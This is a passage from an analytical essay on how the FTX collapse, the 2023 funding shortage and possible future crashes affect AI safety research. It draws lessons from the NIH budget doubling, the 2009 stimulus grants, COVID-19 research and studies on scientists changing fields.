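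Braun wrote that leading interpretability researchers could assess far more proposals than funders ask them about, and expected the same in other areas. Another participant was less hopeful about the most ambitious proposals. They guessed that only a few dozen people could assess these seriously, and that many of those people had strong opinions and preferred their own directions. Two readers of a proposal who share an opinion will tend to make the same mistake, so the second adds much less than it would in the model.

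## What happens to research when the money stops

Research that takes years, as much conceptual work does, needs funding that lasts as long. AI safety has lost a large funder suddenly once, when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Some grantees never received money that the FTX Future Fund had promised them, and others had to return money they had already spent. Groups that had never dealt with FTX were also affected, because other funders had less to give.

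### Unpaid grants and repayments

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. Four days later, the status of all its grants was still unclear, according to Fortune. A researcher who had quit a job because of a promised grant lost the money regardless of the project's quality.

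Grantees who already had their money faced clawbacks, because under US bankruptcy law a charity may have to repay a gift even after spending it as agreed. A 1998 law protects many donations from individuals, but not gifts from companies or gifts made with intent to defraud creditors. The rule is hard on charities, but without it the owners of a failing company could give away money they owed. The charity also got some useful work out of the gift, unlike the people whose money it was.

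Individual grantees had to work out the rules for themselves. Commenters on the forum post *Process for returning FTX funds announced* were unsure whether the FTX Foundation was itself bankrupt, and so whether it was too early to repay the estate. One thought self-employed people might owe tax on a grant and get no relief if they repaid it in a later year. In Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a blogger with $6,000 of unspent grant money concluded that keeping it would be wrong and that it should go to the victims or another good cause.

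The table shows what happened to five organisations. It draws on Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, and statements by ARC and BERI, a charity that supports university researchers working on existential risk. The row on the Center for AI Safety relies on PYMNTS.

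| Recipient | Money from FTX | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Repaid an equal amount |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Estate asked a court for information in October 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million in grants, plus a $1 million deposit | Estate claimed $5 million; Lightcone returned about half its funding |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Returned it, less legal and administrative costs |
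| BERI | Undisclosed | Returned all of it |

ARC found it easy to decide to return its FTX money. It had spent little of it, had other supporters ready to fill the gap, and believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

ARC had said it might reconsider if customers got their money back, and by May 2024 it looked as though they would. The estate had recovered as much as $16.3 billion against about $11 billion owed, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021, and the estate raised $884 million of the total by selling about two-thirds of that stake, according to Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). But customers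 did not benefit from the later rise in the price of bitcoin, so many were still worse off than if FTX had kept their coins safe. ARC returned its grant in 2024.

Effective Ventures was the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Its repayment to the FTX estate was less than 0.2% of what the estate recovered, but equal to about a third of what the main funds gave to AI safety in 2023. Much of the charity's work was outside AI safety, so AI safety research lost less than that. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, which it expected to take one to two years.

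Lightcone's case was the most disruptive. It had spent or committed nearly all its grants by the time FTX failed, and it ran out of money in early 2023. It offered FTX's estate about $700,000, but the estate refused and later sued. Lightcone returned around half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees. If those shares refer to the $4 million in grants, the dispute cost Lightcone about $2.6 million.

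Jaan Tallinn and an affiliated organisation provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, mostly as an advance. Tallinn planned to recover the advance by paying only half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's future recommendations for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. Open Philanthropy's main donors had already stopped funding Lightcone, apparently because of concerns about their reputation. Lightcone's yearly budget fell from $8 million to $3 million, and its leader, Oliver Habryka, spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence.

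Lightcone's loss of money and time mattered for research quality because much conceptual work depends on the forums it runs, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The forums kept running, and many measures of activity on LessWrong peaked in 2023. The damage was probably that Lightcone built less than it otherwise could have.

### The shortage at other funders

Grantees who lost FTX money applied elsewhere, as did people who would otherwise have applied to the Future Fund. The clearest account of the result is *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), an appeal for donations by two staff members of EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. They estimated that the fund could usefully give out $1 million a month, but expected only $2.1 million over the next six months, or $350,000 a month.

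Within about two weeks of the appeal, the fund had $3.3 million, enough to spend $550,000 a month for six months, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money. From January 2022 to April 2023 it had paid out about $760,000 a month, or roughly $10,000 per application. If applications kept arriving at the early-2023 rate of 90 a month, the new budget would come to about $6,000 per application.

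FTX was only one cause of the shortage. Linch and calebp thought much of the fall in donations came from FTX's crash and the gaps it left in other organisations' budgets, but they also blamed weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022, was also replacing its fixed grants with a temporary offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors. Open Philanthropy and the fund both wanted the fund to be more independent, so this change might have happened without FTX.

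The fund's managers believed they were turning away good work. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to finance a third to a half of the AI safety projects he assessed, far more than the fund could afford. Habryka, another manager, said many applications came from MATS fellows who wanted to continue their research, and that these applications were better than usual. Both were quoted in a fundraising appeal, so they had a reason to stress the quality of unfunded projects.

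### The 2023 debate about new organisations

The shortage contributed to an argument over whether AI safety needed more organisations. One founder, who was hiring at the time, guessed that there were between two and 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one was for people who might need six months and decent mentoring. The founder had no formal method and acknowledged being biased.

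Another participant reported that the Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring for lack of money, that FAR could hire only one research engineer over the following few months, and that fewer than half of a recent group of MATS fellows had received grants for independent research. These reports look like strong evidence that a lack of money was holding the field back, but others disputed this.

One fund manager replied that independent research suits few beginners, so refusing to fund some MATS fellows was not necessarily a mistake. The manager added that the hiring freezes mattered only if the extra staff would have done valuable work. The participant who had listed the freezes answered that both organisations had published impressive papers, but later withdrew the firm conclusion that funding was the bottleneck.

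Large funders were also telling people they wanted to spend heavily on AI safety. One explanation for why applicants were still rejected is that these funders had too few people to choose the grants. A Long-Term Future Fund manager had the impression that Open Philanthropy had only one person making grants for technical AI safety. Donations alone would not fix a shortage of grantmakers, though to a rejected applicant it looks the same as a shortage of money.

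Founders may also have held back because they couldn't tell how much money was available, while funders waited for founders to come forward. If so, a funder could have ended the wait simply by announcing what it would fund. The founder who estimated the talent gap proposed a standard one-year starter grant of $100,000–300,000 per person for groups of up to five.

### How a contraction can lower quality

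When funding falls back to its old level, a field does not return to its old condition, because people have by then left other jobs and begun long projects. Some of those projects end before they produce anything. Researchers also decide against starting some new projects because they fear that the next grant won't come.

Suppose a researcher on one-year grants can do three one-year projects, each worth 1 point, or one three-year project worth 6 points. The long project is worth nothing if it stops early. The table shows the expected value of each plan for different chances that the funder renews the grant each year.

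| Chance of renewal | Short projects | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.5 |

If the chance of renewal is below about 56%, a researcher who cares only about doing good should choose the short projects, even though the long one would be worth twice as much if finished. Half-finished research usually has some value, which lowers the threshold, but fear of a crash can still change people's choice of topics well before one happens.

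A contraction also changes who stays. In a hypothetical group of 100 independent researchers, 20 are outstanding. Companies have offered jobs to 16 of the outstanding researchers and 24 of the others. Grants are then delayed for six months, and half the people with offers in each group accept them. Of the 80 researchers who remain, 12 are outstanding, so the outstanding share has fallen from 20% to 15%, although no funder has made a bad decision. Among those without offers, people with savings can wait for the next round more easily than people with children or debts, whatever the quality of their work.

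In the LessWrong discussion of *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, a fund manager guessed that the lack of grants was sending more researchers to Anthropic. The manager knew people who were interviewing for teams that make Anthropic's models more capable, because they wanted some job security and a job close to safety. Another manager thought this was probably true at the time, but expected that with a lower bar for funding, some people who received retraining grants would also join such teams.

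A researcher who joins a company's alignment team still works on safety, often with better colleagues and more computing power, so the move is not always a loss. The loss is greatest when the researcher had an unusual idea that no company would pay for, or when the new job is to make models more powerful.

### Whether the higher bar removed weak work

A smaller budget can also improve the average project. The Long-Term Future Fund's new bar would have excluded 28% of its earlier 2022 grants, and if its scores tracked quality, those were mostly the weakest ones. People who had applied mainly because money was easy to get may have lost interest.

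When funding cuts raise the average quality of research, they still usually reduce its total value. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of equal size, of which 72 are worth 10 points each and 28 are worth 5. Cutting the weaker 28 raises the average from 8.6 to 10 but lowers the total from 860 to 720, so the field loses 28% of the money and 16% of the value. This would be worthwhile if the fund could spend the money on something better, but after a crash it no longer has that money.

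However, only part of the 2023 contraction came from funders raising their standards for grants. FTX's bankruptcy cancelled good and bad grants alike, and the estate pursued recipients regardless of the quality of their work. The claim that the contraction removed weak projects is therefore plausible for the Long-Term Future Fund but poorly supported for the Future Fund's grantees.

The Future Fund's records would allow an unusually good test of how much harm sudden cancellation does. Some grantees received their money before November 2022, while others had passed the same review but were still waiting. Which group a grantee was in probably depended mostly on approval dates and paperwork. Researchers could compare what the two groups had produced by 2025, with experts rating the work without knowing who had been paid. Cancellation did serious harm if the unpaid group produced much less high-quality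 research, and little harm if most of its members found other money or moved to equally useful jobs. The comparison would somewhat understate the harm, because clawbacks also disrupted some of the paid group.

Someone could test the effect of the Long-Term Future Fund's higher bar by following applicants who would have passed the 2022 bar but failed the new one. In 2023, the fund was working with outside investigators to evaluate its past grants, but a study of grants alone would miss these applicants.

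AI safety had nearly three times as many full-time workers in 2025 as in 2022, so the funding contraction did not stop people from entering the field. It could still have driven away a few dozen researchers with unusual ideas, since losing them would barely have changed the headcount.

### How exposed today's donors are

Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Much of the couple's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is spending heavily on AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. If Anthropic's founders and staff start giving on a large scale, the field's funding will depend even more on AI share prices.

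80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists gave less than $5 billion in total to AI safety up to mid-2026, and suggests that the field could receive that much every year if Ransohoff's forecast is right. The table compares a crash at the 2026 level of giving with one in a later year, when new donors from AI companies give another $3 billion. It uses invented percentages for the losses. Shares in AI companies lose 70% of their value, Good Ventures loses 30% and other funders lose 20%, and everyone cuts giving in proportion.

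| Amounts in millions | 2026 | After a crash | Later year | After a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $1,000 | $700 | $1,000 | $700 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 | $75 | $250 | $75 |
| Other existing funders | $600 | $480 | $600 | $480 |
| New donors from AI companies | none | none | $3,000 | $900 |
| Total | $1,850 | $1,255 | $4,850 | $2,155 |
| Fall | | 32% | | 56% |

In the later year, the field would still have more money after the crash than it had in 2026. But organisations would have hired staff and rented offices expecting $4.85 billion, and more than half of that would disappear. Rapid growth before a crash can therefore do damage even if the field ends up richer than it started.

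The table's assumption of proportional cuts may be too pessimistic. A foundation can keep its grants steady by spending a larger share of what it has left, and money already donated and converted to cash is safe from a fall in share prices. But donors who have pledged shares and not yet given them could cut back more than proportionally, because they may postpone giving until the price recovers.

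Researchers would also have fewer places to go than in 2023, when AI companies were hiring. A fall in AI shares could lead those companies to cut staff just as nonprofits ran short of money. Fewer of the best researchers would leave for company jobs, but more might leave AI safety altogether. The effect on safety would depend on why shares fell. If AI progress had slowed, the field would have more time to rebuild. If investors had overpaid for shares, dangerous systems could arrive on the same schedule with fewer people working on safety.

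### Protection against sudden loss

Multi-year grants, such as Redwood Research's two-year grant and Epoch AI's three-year one, let people plan long projects. But a three-year promise backed by shares in one company may be worth little after a crash, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered. A funder can guard against this by paying in advance, or by holding enough cash and bonds to cover everything it has promised. However, money set aside for the third year of a disappointing project can't go to a better one.

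Reserves give an organisation time to find new donors. When Lightcone published its appeal in late 2024, it had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next year, so its cash would have lasted about 24 days. As an organisation grows, its reserves cover less time unless donors add to them. A reserve of $2 million lasts a year if the organisation spends $2 million annually, but only four months if it spends $6 million. Funders that encourage grantees to expand should also pay for larger reserves.

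Having several donors helps less than it seems if the same event can affect them all. Lightcone had three large funders in 2022. One went bankrupt, another stopped its funding over worries about reputation, and the third withheld half its support to recover what it had advanced for the settlement. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb helped Lightcone survive by giving $1 million each in 2023. But both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, so they might not have given in a worse year for that market. Government grants and donors whose wealth comes from unrelated industries offer better protection against a fall in AI shares.

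Organisations can also limit their ties to a donor they distrust. In the discussion of the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues, Habryka said he had thought Bankman-Fried dishonest but accepted the grants anyway, partly because this left more of other funders' money for other projects. But he chose a different funder for a loan to buy property, because a long-term arrangement would have tied Lightcone more closely to FTX.

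Lightcone bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference venue, while FTX was encouraging it to expand aggressively. The venue brought in $1.8 million in 2024, $800,000 more than Lightcone had projected, and Lightcone expected it to break even in 2025. Most research groups have nothing similar to rent out, and those that test AI models would risk their independence by charging the companies they examine.

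A shared emergency fund could be cheaper than a large reserve at every organisation. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of losing its main funder in a given year, and the losses are unrelated, the chance that four or more will need help in the same year is about 2%. But a fall in AI shares could hit all 20 together, so the fund would need much more money, and donors would have to keep it in assets that do not fall with those shares.

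## Evidence from other sciences whose budgets rose fast

AI safety has had two funding surges and one contraction, and so much else changed each time that nobody can isolate the effect of the money. Biomedical research offers better evidence. Its largest public funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), publishes detailed records of its applications, grants and resulting papers, and Congress has twice given it a large sum at short notice.

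### The NIH doubling

Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget in five years, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the rise after inflation at 76%, compared with 40% over the previous decade. Growth then stopped almost immediately. The budget rose 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, by which time rising research costs had cut its real value by about 11%.

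The table shows what happened to the NIH's main grants for individual researchers and their labs.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to first-time applicants | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous winners | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to previous winners | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
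| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the NIH's budget was doubling, applications grew nearly as fast as grants, so success rates hardly changed. By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these grants than in 1998, even though its budget was about twice as large in cash terms. This was partly because the average new award rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006.

The NIH also pays for multi-year projects out of annual budgets, which makes the end of a surge feel like a cut. Suppose a funder with a budget of $100 million makes four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year, so 25 grants end each year and 25 new ones replace them. The budget then rises by $20 million a year for five years. In the fifth year, the 45 grants made in the first year of the expansion end and the budget rises by another $20 million, so the funder can make 65 new grants. In the sixth year, the budget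 stays at $200 million and only 45 grants end, so the number of new grants falls by 31%.

Researchers responded to the worse odds by applying more often. The average winner of a new grant submitted 1.7 proposals in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007, and the share who won on their first attempt fell from 51% to 28%. The fall in the success rate per application therefore slightly exaggerates how much harder it became for each person to win a grant. Among previous winners, the share of applicants who got a grant in a given year fell from 41.5% to 29.5% between 2003 and 2006, a drop of 29%, while the success rate per application fell by 33%. The extra proposals also strained peer review, because the NIH needed the people writing them as reviewers.

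Postdocs, researchers with a doctorate who work in someone else's lab on a temporary contract, bore much of the adjustment. Their number grew quickly during the doubling, while the number of lab heads barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs in the 1970s, but in the 2000s no more than 20–30% could expect an academic research post. The average age at which researchers won their first main NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 by 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for this rise, because it began much earlier, but they point out that the NIH did not use the new money to reverse it.

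*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) tested how the doubling of the NIH budget affected postdocs. It used surveys of about 3,700 postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to compare changes among biomedical postdocs with changes in other fields, which depended much less on the NIH. The doubling kept biomedical postdocs in their posts about six months longer but did not significantly change the number of papers each published. One interpretation is that the money supported postdocs while they waited for permanent jobs that did not exist.

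However, the estimated rise in papers, about 9% per postdoc, is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of more than 20%. The surveys also asked about the previous five years, so some of the papers date from before the doubling. Permanent residents who were not citizens published about 44% more, though the sample included only 492 of them. If there are more postdocs and each produces as much as before, total output still rises.

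### Whether the doubling bought better research

The doubling of the NIH budget had surprisingly little visible effect on total research output. Biomedical publications from US labs grew at a steady rate after 1999, and the share of American scientific papers in biology and medicine did not rise, although those fields' share of the research budget did. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed NIH grants between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant only slightly increased how much they published, though the increase was larger for younger scientists. Some of those who missed out probably found other funding, in which case the comparison understates the overall effect of research funding.

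None of this shows that the doubling failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it, and a count of papers misses any improvement in their quality. There is also good evidence that NIH money generally produces useful results. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used quirks in the NIH's review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. It found that extra funding led to more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Overall, the evidence suggests that the money bought research, but probably less than the same sum would have bought if Congress had spread the increase over more years.

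Research quality may suffer more in the years after a surge than during it. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014), four senior biologists describe their field after the NIH's grant success rate had fallen from around 30% to the low teens and its real resources were at least a quarter below their 2003 level. They argue that applicants and reviewers had become conservative, that the system favoured people who could guarantee results, and that scientists rushed to publish and exaggerated their findings. Senior scientists had also become harder to recruit as reviewers, partly because choosing among many excellent proposals for very few grants is unpleasant.

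These are the observations of experienced people, not measurements, and one of them, Harold Varmus, directed the NIH when the doubling began. The 2008 recession and later budget cuts also contributed to the problem. But their explanation of why it lasts is persuasive. Trainees do most of the research in labs, so each successful scientist trains far more people than the field needs as replacements. New money creates future applicants, and the field soon needs another increase to support them. The biologists still wanted a larger budget, as long as it grew predictably.

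Freeman and Van Reenen make the general case for gradual growth. They assume that disruption rises faster than the size of an expansion, so opening five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring ten people in one year causes 100 units of disruption, while hiring two a year for five years causes 20.

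But slow growth also means less work gets done in the meantime. Ten people hired at the start provide 50 person-years of work over those five years, compared with 30 if two arrive each year. The fast plan produces more work unless the disruption of hiring everyone at once wastes 20 person-years or more. Someone who thinks research is worth much more now than in five years should accept even more disruption.

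### Money that turns into pay

When scientists are scarce, part of any new budget goes into paying the existing ones more. Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government spending significantly raised scientists' pay, because most research spending is salaries and the number of trained scientists can't rise quickly. The effect was largest in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, so a general boom in engineers' pay is a less likely explanation.

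If a field spends all its money on salaries, and its spending rises 50% while pay rises 20%, the amount of labour rises by 25% (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). Measuring research effort in dollars would make the field's growth look twice as large as it was. Goolsbee estimates a smaller error, with conventional estimates of how well research subsidies work perhaps 30–50% too high. The true gain would then be about 7–8% where 10% was predicted.

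The share of a funding surge that goes to higher pay depends on how strongly the supply of researchers responds to the surge. The table shows the effect of tripling spending in the same simple field.

| Extra researchers for each 1% rise in pay | Pay | Amount of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.4 times as high | 1.2 times as much |
| 1% | 1.7 times as high | 1.7 times as much |
| 3% | 1.3 times as high | 2.3 times as much |

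The top row is roughly what a funder might face over a single year if the work needs scarce specialists. The bottom row is more plausible over a decade, because higher pay attracts students and people have time to retrain. Pay increases can also improve quality by keeping good researchers who would otherwise leave. Goolsbee's result is therefore a reason to expect less from a surge in its early years, but it doesn't justify holding down researchers' pay.

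Government spending also hurt employers who received none of it. A computer manufacturer had to pay its electrical engineers more because defence projects were competing for them, so some private research became too expensive.

### What it costs to move scientists to a new topic

A funder can get around a shortage by recruiting scientists from other subjects, but this is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined which scientists applied to NIH calls for research on particular topics. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that the NIH had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation. Myers considered this a small shift. Those figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year.

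Scientists mostly applied to funding calls already close to their work. Having work in the top 1% for similarity to a call raised a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as having work at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The amount of money offered mattered much less.

Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the large extra cost of attracting them to a chosen topic. The draft had concluded that directed and undirected research were about equally worthwhile.

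Evidence is mixed on how well scientists do after changing subject. A large study of papers and patents found a "pivot penalty": the further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer for The Unjournal praised the study's data but thought it had neglected the benefits of pivoting and other explanations for the penalty, such as rewards that arrive later. However, *Become a better you* (2021) found that, among more than 14,000 scientists, those who changed direction more were more likely to see their citations rise, and that moving into fashionable fields did not explain this.

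The positive result may partly reflect who chooses to move. Scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to try something else, and their citations might have recovered anyway. Scientists who move because they found a better idea may also do better than those who move because a funder offered them money.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies PhD applicants, who are at the start of their careers and have less expertise to lose. Those who wanted to change discipline were less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so there was no sign that a few outstanding successes made up for the failures. A reference from someone who had published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, though this result is only suggestive. Such a reference might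 reassure the admissions committee or show that the applicant had already begun to learn the subject.

### The projects just below the cut-off

Because the doubling changed many things at once, the US economic stimulus of 2009 allows a cleaner test of what happens when a funder lowers its threshold for funding. Congress gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, and the NIH used $1.73 billion of it on proposals that reviewers had already considered worth funding but that it had not had enough money to support. The researchers had applied before anyone knew about the stimulus, so the extra money could not have attracted them.

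*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 regular projects that had answered the same calls. It measured each project's impact by its most-cited paper. The stimulus projects scored 13.8% lower per dollar on this measure and produced about 9% fewer papers per dollar, though the latter difference was less certain.

The stimulus projects were no more likely than the others to produce nothing. They differed most in their chance of producing a paper in the most-cited 5%, which was 2.2 percentage points lower. That is a substantial loss, because the sample of nearly 34,000 papers contained only about 1,700 such papers, enough for roughly 13% of the projects to have one each. NIH reviewers could apparently recognise some of the best projects in advance, but not the ones that would produce nothing.

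Stimulus projects tended to start later, which gave their papers less time to collect citations, but a 14–19% gap in impact remained among projects that began between May and September 2009. Controlling for team size, earlier grants and similar facts about the applicants removed most of the gap. Reviewers may have used these facts as signs of quality, or large, well-funded teams may collect more citations regardless of the merit of their ideas.

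The result is encouraging for a funder whose budget has grown, because each extra dollar bought about 86% as much impact as a regular dollar. But the NIH was funding proposals it already had, which qualified people had written and reviewers had read at a normal pace. The $1.73 billion was also small for an agency that spends $25–30 billion a year. The experiment shows that the next few proposals on a good list are nearly as good as the ones above them, but not how far down the list that remains true or what happens when the money changes who applies.

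How a funder organises new money also seems to matter. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* compares awards from a large brain research programme with the NIH's regular five-year grants over 2014–2023. Most of the programme's awards had fewer total citations than regular grants, but their papers tended to be cited more relative to others in their field. The awards for large teams had far more papers and citations than any other group compared, and they also did well per dollar. The NIH did not assign labs to these awards at random, so the teams may have been stronger to begin with.

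### The COVID-19 rush

In 2020, thousands of researchers switched to studying COVID-19 within weeks. *Methodological Quality of COVID-19 Clinical Research* (Jung et al., 2021) scored the quality of 686 clinical papers on the disease and compared them with earlier papers from the same journals. Journals accepted the typical COVID-19 paper in 13 days, compared with 110 for the earlier ones. The COVID-19 papers scored lower for every type of study, from simple reports on a group of patients to randomised trials.

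The comparison covers the first months of the pandemic, when doctors had few patients to study and good reason to publish imperfect information. It also combines the effects of money, urgency, fast review and newcomers to the field. Still, it is the most direct evidence that average research quality can fall when a field expands suddenly.

The same rush also produced some of the most useful medical research in decades. In the RECOVERY trial, British hospitals enrolled thousands of patients under one simple set of rules. Within about three months, the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Regulators authorised the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

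These successes had advantages that money could not have created in 2020. Vaccine developers had worked on the underlying technology for years, and British hospitals already had a national network for running trials. Researchers also agreed to judge treatments by whether they reduced deaths, so one large trial could outweigh dozens of weak studies. Fields without such a clear measure have a harder time discarding bad papers.

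### Very large fields

Even if quality holds up at first, a field might grow too large for new ideas to get noticed. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 5.7% when it published 100,000.

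Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read rely on well-known work. New ideas then get too little attention for any of them to gain a following. If they are right, adding researchers could slow a field's progress, because each new paper makes the others harder to find.

Citations may be a poor guide to progress, though. A paper that describes a standard method can collect citations for decades while people use the method to discover new things. Fields also tend to grow as they age, and an older field may have fewer basic discoveries left to make, however many people work in it. A stable list of famous papers could even mean that researchers have settled some questions correctly.

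Estimates of research productivity depend on how output is measured. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses an estimate that the number of people working on transistors had grown 18-fold since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Measured by that growth rate, the average researcher had become 18 times less productive. But each researcher was adding more transistors than before, because 35% of many millions is far more than 35% of a few thousand. The change took more than four decades, so it is weak evidence about a sudden rise in funding.

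### Which findings apply to AI safety

The finding about pay applies differently to AI safety, because AI companies set the wages for AI talent and donors are too small a part of the market to do so. A nonprofit that wants to keep an experienced researcher has to offer something closer to what a company would pay. AI safety organisations are like Goolsbee's computer manufacturers, whose costs rose because other employers were hiring. Donors would therefore learn more from the number of researchers at each level of experience than from the amount of money spent.

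The difficulty of changing topics probably matters even more for AI safety than for medicine, because the field has to recruit most of its senior people from other fields. The difficulty depends on the work. A machine-learning researcher who starts testing models for dangerous behaviour uses nearly the same skills as before. A mathematician who starts working on agent foundations has to learn which problems matter and may have to give up an established reputation. If scientists respond to calls for proposals as they do at the NIH, a general offer of money will mostly attract people to empirical work. A funder that wants conceptual work would have to pay more per person or find the few people whose research is already close to it.

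The NIH stimulus result is a reasonable guide for an established funder that has recently turned down proposals it liked, as the Long-Term Future Fund had in 2023. It is a poor guide to funding new organisations, newcomers or applicants who appeared because of the money. AI safety giving is on course to triple in a single year, a far larger change than the NIH made by funding proposals slightly further down its list.

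Private donors can more easily avoid the squeeze that followed the NIH doubling, because a foundation, unlike the NIH, can carry money over from one year to the next. But a foundation can also change its priorities faster than Congress, and AI safety has no guaranteed minimum like the NIH's tens of billions of dollars a year. Donors who still choose to grow quickly should expect to fund the adjustment afterwards, when the people they attracted apply for their second and third grants.

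AI safety is less likely to build up a long queue of postdocs waiting for permanent posts, because its ties to universities are weak and people who can't find a research post can often get a well-paid job at an AI company. But people in the field could still move from one fellowship or short grant to the next without getting a permanent position. Training programmes, which already know where their alumni work, could check for this by recording how many temporary posts each person has held and how long they took to find a permanent one.

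AI safety is currently far too small for the overcrowding that Chu and Evans describe, but readers at crowded machine-learning conferences may still overlook a new safety idea. The COVID-19 evidence is relevant mainly because it shows how quickly researchers corrected their mistakes. Empirical safety researchers could run something like the RECOVERY trial, with many groups testing competing methods on the same models under the same rules. Conceptual researchers have no such test, so weak conceptual papers written during a surge could influence the field for much longer.
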